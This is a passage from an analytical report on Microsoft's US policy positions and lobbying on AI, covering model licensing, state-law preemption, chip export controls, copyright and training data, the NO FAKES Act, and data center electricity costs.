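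Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, raised a milder objection at the hearing with Smith. He accepted stricter licensing for AI in high-risk sectors, but he wanted academics and entrepreneurs to be able to release models "without huge barriers". He also doubted that the government could control who builds models, because developers can train them in any country and most fit on a large USB drive. These critics also had interests at stake, since IBM promotes open models and Nvidia sells more chips if more companies build AI.

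Smith accepted part of the criticism. He told Ossoff that a license should not be so hard to get that only a few big companies could manage it, and in his written testimony he listed the effect on open-source models among the issues Congress had to consider. Microsoft also said in its paper that a licensed data center did not have to belong to a giant cloud company, and that developers could build their own.

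The terms of the model license support Microsoft to some extent. A threshold based on compute would have exempted most startups and put the first costs on OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested billions. A slow regulator could also have delayed the models that Microsoft's own products depended on. The planned switch to a capability test weakens this defense, though. Smith imagined an academic building a cheap open-source model that does only four things well, one of which could help someone create a dangerous virus, and he thought that model would need safety controls too.

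Critics had a better case on data centers. Microsoft had built a supercomputer in Iowa with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips for OpenAI's exclusive use, and it rented computing power to many other developers. Its proposal would have required anyone with a highly capable model to use an approved data center, and Microsoft's would almost certainly have qualified. Other large companies' data centers would have qualified too. In its AI Access Principles, published the following February, Microsoft (2024) named Amazon, Google, Oracle and IBM as other established cloud providers. The rule would therefore have helped large cloud companies as a group more than Microsoft in particular. A smaller company could have applied, but it would have had to spread the cost of compliance over far fewer customers.

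The proposal would have restricted developers of open models the most. They publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and run it, which means they cannot promise that it will stay in licensed data centers. Unless the regulator made an exception, Microsoft's rule would in effect have banned them from publishing the weights of any highly capable model. Smith replied that Microsoft was building safety controls into its data centers so that open models could run there. That helps people who rent from Microsoft, but not those who want to run a model on their own machines. Whether such a ban would be a flaw depends on how dangerous the models are, because a developer cannot recall weights once people have copied them.

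### How Microsoft stopped asking

Microsoft still supported licensing in October 2023. Before the UK's AI Safety Summit, it told the UK government that it backed a coordinated global licensing regime for frontier models, according to *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* (2023), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill by the end of that year, but Congress never passed a licensing law. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on October 30, 2023, included a few similar duties. Developers had to tell the government about very large training runs and share their safety test results, but they did not need permission to go ahead. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

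Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell also planned a licensing bill for deploying advanced models, according to a Politico report summarized by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In April 2024 they introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, which relied on voluntary standards instead. The bill would have given the US AI Safety Institute a basis in law, an issue Microsoft was lobbying on by 2025.

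Smith returned to the Senate in May 2025 with different priorities. In *Winning the AI Race*, Smith (2025) named three for the government: faster innovation, wider use of AI at home, and exports to allies. His requests included quicker federal permits, more money for basic research, and training for workers. Model licensing was not among the priorities. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Transcript* that Smith and the other three witnesses, including Altman, urged lawmakers to take a hands-off approach.

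Smith still supported some federal role. Cantwell asked the witnesses whether AI needed standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical guidance for industry. Smith said yes, while Altman thought they could help but were not needed, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025). NIST's standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, so Smith was supporting a much smaller federal role than licensing.

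In spring 2025, the Trump administration collected comments on its AI Action Plan, including from TechNet (2025), a trade group whose members include many leading AI developers, and BSA (2025), a software trade group to which Microsoft belongs. Such comments are compromises among many members, so they are weak evidence of what any one member wants. The plan, released in July 2025, did not propose licenses for AI models.

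Licensing is also absent from Microsoft's 2026 lobbying reports, so the company seems to have stopped asking for it, though it has not publicly withdrawn the proposal. The change of administration is the most likely reason, since neither the White House nor the Republican majority in Congress wanted a new AI regulator.

### State laws and preemption

Without a federal law, states passed their own. Colorado passed one in 2024 on the use of AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, and California passed one in 2025 that requires large developers to publish their safety plans. Technology companies complained of a patchwork of state laws and asked for preemption, a federal rule that overrides them. Smith had not asked for preemption in his 2023 testimony, and the framework he praised there raised the possibility of letting state attorneys general help enforce federal AI law.

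The first serious attempt to block state AI laws was a proposed ten-year ban in 2025, which the Senate removed from the budget bill by a vote of 99 to 1. Before the vote, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta were urging senators to pass the ban. INCOMPAS, a trade association whose members include all four companies, publicly supported it.

The Guardian reported that June, however, that Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, had told a meeting of AI researchers that a ban on state regulation would hold the field back, because good rules and controls can speed up progress. He was speaking as a scientist, and his remarks do not show what Microsoft's lobbyists were asking for. The Financial Times report is also inconclusive, since a lobbyist "acting for" Microsoft might have been working for a trade group that the company helps to fund. Microsoft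 probably favored some form of preemption, which would have spared it from following different rules in each state, but the evidence is secondhand.

At the same May 2025 hearing as Smith, Michael Intrator, chief executive of the cloud company CoreWeave, asked for consistent rules "across all jurisdictions", according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 119-143*. That comes close to a public request for preemption, but it came from CoreWeave rather than Microsoft.

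Republican leaders tried again late in 2025, through the annual defense bill, and gave up in early December. Trump signed an executive order on December 11. It required the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so the order also called for a bill that would override many of them, with exceptions for areas such as child safety.

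The White House published its recommendations for that bill in March 2026. It called for preemption and advised Congress not to create a new federal body to write AI rules, nearly the opposite of what Microsoft had wanted in 2023. Senator Marsha Blackburn released her own draft bill the same month. Microsoft's in-house report for that spring doesn't name either proposal, though its general "AI Legislation" entry could cover both.

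### Narrower laws and voluntary promises

Microsoft has been more consistent in asking for laws against particular abuses. In July 2024 it asked Congress for a "deepfake fraud statute", which would give prosecutors a specific law against scams that use AI-generated voices, images or video. It also wanted Congress to make AI providers label synthetic content, and wanted federal and state laws on child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual intimate images to cover AI-generated versions.

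Microsoft's support for labeling goes back to its 2023 proposals, when it wanted the public to know if AI had made or altered a video, image or recording. Smith preferred labels to removal even for a doctored video of a presidential candidate. He told Blumenthal that taking it down would make technology companies into censors.

These requests make the lobbying reports easier to interpret. Microsoft publicly asked for a law against deepfake fraud and later lobbied on the AI Fraud Accountability Act, so it very likely supports at least the bill's aim. The same is true of the AI Ready Data Act, since Smith asked the government in his 2025 testimony to open more of its data for training AI.

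In his 2023 testimony, Smith also asked Congress to require federal contractors to attest that they followed standards based on NIST's guide to managing AI risks, starting with contractors that sell AI for important decisions about people's rights or access to services. The guide was voluntary, and Microsoft promised to follow it.

Microsoft made several other promises that it could change or drop without breaking a federal AI law. It signed the White House's voluntary safety commitments in July 2023. It also said it would publish a yearly report on how it manages AI and have experts outside its product teams test high-risk systems. Its 2024 AI Access Principles, which cover competition, were also voluntary.

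Hawley pressed Smith on the difference at the 2023 hearing. He asked Smith to commit on the spot to raising the minimum age for Microsoft's Bing chatbot from 13, but Smith would only agree to discuss it. When Hawley asked why parents should trust the company, Smith replied that he was not asking for trust and that this was the reason for a licensing obligation, and Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed. Two years later, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, the bill on chatbots and minors that Microsoft has lobbied on.

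## Chip exports, copyright and data centers

Microsoft runs its AI services on advanced chips that it buys mostly from Nvidia, and it wants to install many of them abroad. In February 2025 it asked the Trump administration to loosen Biden-era limits on where those chips could go. Later that year it reportedly backed a bill that would have given US buyers priority over Chinese ones.

### The AI diffusion rule

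The Commerce Department announced the AI diffusion rule on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The rule sorted countries into three tiers and limited how many advanced AI chips most of them could import. The examples in the table come from GZERO Media's *Did Biden's chip rules go too far* and Microsoft, and the estimate of the national cap comes from the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

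| Tier | Examples | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | Canada, United Kingdom | Few limits |
| Second | India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland, United Arab Emirates (UAE) | Roughly 50,000 chips per country through 2027, or double that with a US agreement |
| Third | China, Russia | Cut off |

In a second-tier country, officials would normally approve export licenses until the country reached its cap and refuse them afterward. Large cloud companies had another route, described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). A company that met the government's security conditions could get one authorization to build data centers almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries. An American company would have to keep at least half its controlled chips in the United States and at least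 three-quarters in the United States and allied countries, with no more than 7 percent in any single country outside that group. With a million chips, it could put up to 70,000 each in the UAE and India, as long as it kept no more than 250,000 outside the allied group in total.

In a February 27 Microsoft blog post, *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, Brad Smith asked the new administration to remove the rule's numerical caps and stop putting friendly countries in a second tier. He wanted to keep the rule's security standards for data centers and its measures to stop adversaries from using advanced AI services. Smith argued that customers in second-tier countries would worry about running out of American computing power and turn to China.

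Microsoft had a direct commercial interest in this. It had data centers in several second-tier countries, and Smith had just announced a $700 million expansion in Poland. In the UAE, Microsoft was building data centers with the Emirati company G42, in which it had invested $1.5 billion.

The caps may have restricted Microsoft less than the post implies. Smith wrote that more than half of the $80 billion Microsoft was spending on AI infrastructure would go to the United States, so the requirement to keep half its chips there looked manageable. The 7 percent limit could still have blocked a very large project in one country. His warning about China was more plausible in the long term than in the short term. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversaw export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, which left little for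 export.

The Biden administration had defended the rule as a way to keep the most advanced AI training in the United States and closely allied countries. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also criticized the limits on the same day as Smith, and Nvidia's chief executive had made a similar appeal, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia Urge Trump to Revise Chip Export Curbs* (2025).

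The Commerce Department withdrew the rule on May 13, two days before companies had to start complying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) lists the damage from "downgrading" dozens of countries to second-tier status among the reasons. Smith had made a similar complaint, but this is weak evidence of Microsoft's influence, since Nvidia and Amazon had asked for much the same thing and the administration was already discarding Biden's AI policies. The department also dropped the security provisions that Smith had wanted to keep, and promised a replacement rule.

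Two months later Smith warned against new controls and urged the administration to expand or repeat its AI deal with the UAE (Export Compliance Daily, *Microsoft President Hopes US Builds on AI Chip Deal With UAE*, 2025). In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had received licenses to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more Nvidia A100 chips there. A year later the Commerce Department tightened its rules on selling AI chips to third-party data centers abroad, restricting sales to those in arms-embargoed countries and requiring licenses for five more countries (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

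Smith's blog post would not have counted as a lobbying contact, because the LDA exempts published articles. The trade page of Microsoft's *Lobbying Report* for the second quarter of 2026 has only three entries: digital trade policies in trade agreements, US-China trade relations, and sanctions. It lists the Commerce Department and the National Security Council among the bodies contacted. Both have a role in chip export policy, but they also handle many other trade questions.

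### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced processors to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries under arms embargoes. Republican Senator Jim Banks sponsored it, and in 2025 the Senate included it in its version of the annual defense authorization bill. Its stated purpose was to keep American customers from waiting behind Chinese technology companies for scarce chips.

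The Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft publicly supported the bill and that Amazon's cloud division supported it privately, according to BusinessWorld's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia's exports to China, WSJ reports*. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and Microsoft did not immediately respond to its questions, according to Ammon News' *Amazon, Microsoft Back Effort to Curb Nvidia's Exports to China*. The claim about Microsoft is still fairly credible because it concerns a public position that the company could easily have corrected.

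The bill could have helped Microsoft in two ways. Microsoft buys very large numbers of AI chips and would have gained priority over Chinese customers. The bill would also have let "trusted entities" export chips without government licenses, according to investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports* (2025). A cloud company with that status could have supplied its own foreign data centers more easily. Microsoft's support was consistent with its campaign against the diffusion rule, in which it also wanted fewer limits on its own data centers in friendly countries, and it had never asked for freer chip sales to China.

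Nvidia opposed the bill, which threatened its sales, arguing that it would restrict global competition and limit the computing power available to other countries. Some policy researchers also opposed it. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objected that the bill covered even the older chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argued that clean energy for computing and policies to attract engineers would do more than the bill for the American lead in AI.

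The White House sided with Nvidia. Officials including David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, told Banks the bill would have limited effect because the Commerce Department already regulated chip exports. By November 20 the White House was urging Congress to reject the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025). Congress left the measure out of the final defense bill, which Trump signed in December.

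Lawmakers tried again in July 2026, when they moved to add three different export control bills to the next defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The best known is the AI Overwatch Act, also championed by Banks, which would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require ways to verify where exported chips are, and the MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands to match American limits on chipmaking equipment.

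Senator Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval that congressional leaders needed to include them in the defense bill, which they expected to release within days, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Microsoft's support for the GAIN AI Act doesn't reliably indicate its view of these bills, because none of them is mainly about giving American buyers priority, and a duty to track chips could add to the costs of companies with data centers abroad.

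### Why the defense bill entry settles nothing

Microsoft's report for the second quarter of 2026 lists the defense authorization bill by its Senate and House numbers, S. 4784 and H.R. 8880, but doesn't mention any provision. The entry could be the same whether a lobbyist spent the quarter on chip exports or military software.

The defense bill also affects other parts of Microsoft's business. The version that Trump signed in December 2025 banned the use of engineers in China to maintain sensitive Pentagon cloud systems. *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* (Dudley and Burke, 2025) reports that Congress added the ban after a ProPublica investigation found that Microsoft had relied on such engineers for nearly a decade. Microsoft also sells the Pentagon AI and cybersecurity services, which have their own entries on the same page.

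The rest of the page points slightly toward military business. It lists contacts with the Defense Department and both chambers of Congress, but not with the Commerce Department, which runs export controls. The quarter also ended in June, before lawmakers moved to put the three chip bills into the defense bill. Still, Microsoft's lobbyists could have discussed a possible chip amendment with Congress that spring.

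In 2026 the Trump administration planned to ban imports of new Chinese optical transceivers, a key component in AI data centers. Microsoft and other companies pressed it to drop the plan, according to three people cited in AsiaOne's *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026). The second-quarter entry on US-China trade relations could cover a dispute like this as well as chip exports.

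### Copyright and AI training

To train a language model, developers copy huge numbers of books, articles and web pages, many of them under copyright. AI companies argue that this is fair use, a legal doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Whether copying qualifies depends partly on its purpose and on whether the result harms the market for the original.

Microsoft told the US Copyright Office in October 2023 that requiring consent to train on accessible works "would chill AI innovation". It argued that developers could not realistically get permission for data on the scale they needed, even when they knew who owned each work. It also argued that a licensing requirement would shut out startups and leave AI to a few rich companies or to developers in countries with looser rules.

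Microsoft's concern that copyright licensing would create barriers to startups is in tension with its request that year for licensing of the most capable AI models, which critics said would protect large companies. The two positions are compatible, since model licenses would have applied to a handful of developers and copyright licenses to nearly everyone who trains a model. But Microsoft showed much more concern about startups when discussing copyright licenses, which it would have had to pay for itself.

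Microsoft has a lot of money at stake in copyright policy. The New York Times sued Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles without permission. Microsoft has also promised to defend commercial customers of its Copilot AI products against copyright suits over what the products generate, and to pay any damages, as long as the customers used its safeguards. But it also owns valuable software and video games, so it has reasons to want strong copyright protection in other areas.

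Publishers dispute that AI companies learn only general patterns from their work. In 2023, the News/Media Alliance, a trade group for news publishers, argued that developers relied especially heavily on journalism because of its quality, and that chatbots then competed with publishers by summarizing their articles. Its members wanted payment and a say in how developers used their work.

The recording industry makes a similar argument in terms that suit the Trump administration's "America first" policies. Mitch Glazier, the head of the Recording Industry Association of America, told Bloomberg Government that weaker protection would give American intellectual property away to the rest of the world. His group paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025. The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers paid outside lobbyists more than Apple or Anthropic did, and an international association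 of scientific and medical publishers hired a Washington firm that autumn. Microsoft has far more money than any of these groups, but it still faces substantial, active opposition.

Some of Microsoft's own deals weaken its claim that licensing is unworkable. In 2024 it agreed to pay HarperCollins to train on some of the publisher's nonfiction books, with the authors' consent. That shows that a developer can license books from a large publisher, but not that anyone could license billions of web pages with scattered or unknown owners.

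The Copyright Office concluded in May 2025 that some training would qualify as fair use, but that copying vast numbers of works to make commercial products that compete with them exceeded fair use, especially when the developer got the works illegally. The next month, two federal judges in California ruled for AI developers on fair use, though one warned that training without permission would often be illegal if it flooded the market with competing works.

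In its March 2026 recommendations to Congress, the White House said it believed that training AI on copyrighted material was legal, but it advised lawmakers to leave the question to the courts. That advice suits Microsoft, which had asked that there be no new consent requirement, reasonably well, though Microsoft could still lose in court.

Microsoft's lobbying report doesn't mention AI training in connection with copyright. The nearest entry is "Software copyright and related policy issues", and the same page lists the Copyright Office and the Executive Office of the President among the bodies contacted.

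### The NO FAKES Act

The same page lists the NO FAKES Act. The version introduced in April 2025 would give everyone a federal right to control realistic digital replicas of themselves, such as a computer-generated recording of a singer performing a song she never sang. Heirs could keep the right for up to 70 years after a person's death. The bill has exceptions for uses such as news, documentaries and parody.

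People could sue anyone who knowingly publishes unauthorized replicas or sells a product designed mainly to make them. Online platforms would have to remove a replica after receiving a valid notice. Microsoft's general-purpose image tools are probably not designed mainly to make unauthorized replicas, but LinkedIn would have to handle removal requests. Microsoft might welcome a single national standard but still want narrower liability or easier rules for platforms.

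OpenAI, IBM and YouTube endorsed the NO FAKES Act. Microsoft lists the bill under both computing and copyright in its lobbying disclosures, which suggests more than passing interest, but the entries do not show whether it supports the bill. Its public request for a law against deepfake fraud does not show this either. A fraud law would punish criminals who use a cloned voice to steal money, while the NO FAKES Act would also let a singer sue over a cloned performance that deceived nobody.

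### Data centers and electricity

On data centers, Microsoft has mostly asked Washington to move faster. Its May 2025 testimony, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, describes spending on land, electricity, broadband connections, chips and liquid cooling. Smith asked for faster federal permits and told senators that the biggest obstacle was a wetlands permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. He said it often took 18 to 24 months, while Microsoft could usually get its state and local permits in six to nine months. He also wanted more investment in the electric grid and in training electricians.

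That July, Trump signed an executive order to speed up data center permits. Among other steps, he directed the Army to consider a nationwide wetlands permit for data centers, which would replace many individual reviews. The order closely matched Smith's request, but other data center companies also wanted faster permits, which the administration had made a priority.

By then the cost of electricity was becoming the harder political problem. When a data center needs new power lines, a utility may spread part of the cost across all its customers. Suppose a utility spends $500 million on equipment for one data center that uses a fifth of the utility's power. If all customers pay in proportion to their use, the data center pays $100 million and the other customers pay $400 million for equipment they didn't need.

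Microsoft promised in January 2026 to "pay our way" so that its data centers would not raise other people's electricity bills. It said it would ask utilities and state regulators to set its rates high enough to cover the cost of its power and the grid improvements it needed. It also said it would work with utilities early to add supply, make its data centers more efficient, and support policies for affordable power. The plan also covered water use, and Microsoft promised not to ask local governments for property tax breaks.

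Microsoft can't carry out the central promise alone because state regulators approve most retail rates. Paying for its own power lines would not always be enough, because in regional electricity markets a surge in demand can raise the price that every utility pays for power. Microsoft would protect other customers only if it also added enough new supply at the right time and place.

The promise came as Trump was pressing technology companies on electricity prices. In March 2026, Microsoft was among the first companies to sign his nonbinding Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which calls on signers to pay for the generation and grid upgrades their data centers need.

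Congress considered stronger measures, which are the subject of Cama (2026), in *Data center boom sparks lobbying surge*, an article for E&E News:

- The Ratepayer Protection Act would direct states to consider whether they need new policies to stop data centers from raising other customers' rates.
- The GRID Act, from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would require new data centers to build their own power generation.
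- A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would halt new data centers nationwide.

Of the three bills, the Ratepayer Protection Act had made the most progress. A House committee approved it in July 2026. At that point a full House vote looked likely in September, but the bill's chances in the Senate were less clear. It was milder than the other two bills because it would leave the final decision to the states.

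Even so, the Data Center Coalition, a trade group whose members include Microsoft, Amazon and Google, opposed the amended version after lawmakers narrowed the bill to data centers and left out other large electricity users. Factories and steel mills can also require expensive new power lines.

Microsoft does not necessarily agree with the coalition. It could be willing to pay its full costs, as it promised in January, and still think the bill unfairly singled out data centers. It could also support the bill despite its trade group's objections.

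Cama names Microsoft among the technology companies that disclosed lobbying on data center legislation between April and June 2026. Microsoft's in-house report for that quarter lists no data center bill, only the long-standing entry on grid reliability. Cama doesn't identify the filing on which the statement is based.

A report from one of Microsoft's outside firms other than Ernst & Young, which lobbied only on taxes, could explain the difference. E&E News might also have counted the grid entry as data center lobbying, or confused the coalition's work with its members' work. The first explanation is the most likely, but no identified filing confirms it.

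Other companies' lobbying on data centers has been easier to follow. Amazon listed "data centers" and "grid modernization" in its report for the last quarter of 2025, and Oracle listed power generation for AI data centers, according to Larreal, Dayak and Lozada in *Utility and AI interests are spending millions lobbying Congress*. Google's report was closer to Microsoft's, mentioning data centers only once and only foreign ones. The Data Center Coalition spent more than $500,000 on federal lobbying that quarter and lobbied the White House and the Energy Department, among others.

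Microsoft belongs to the newer AI Infrastructure Coalition, whose other members include Google, Meta, ExxonMobil and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Former Senator Kyrsten Sinema and former Representative Garret Graves lead it. The group had not appeared in lobbying disclosures by early 2026, according to Tanglis and O'Grady.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate power transmission, makes some of the most important decisions and has been considering new rules for connecting data centers to the grid. Companies can influence its work while disclosing little in LDA filings. Tanglis and O'Grady found that a consulting firm run by a former FERC chairman represents the Data Center Coalition in policy talks at PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC. PJM is not a federal agency, so arguing over its rules there does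 not count as federal lobbying.
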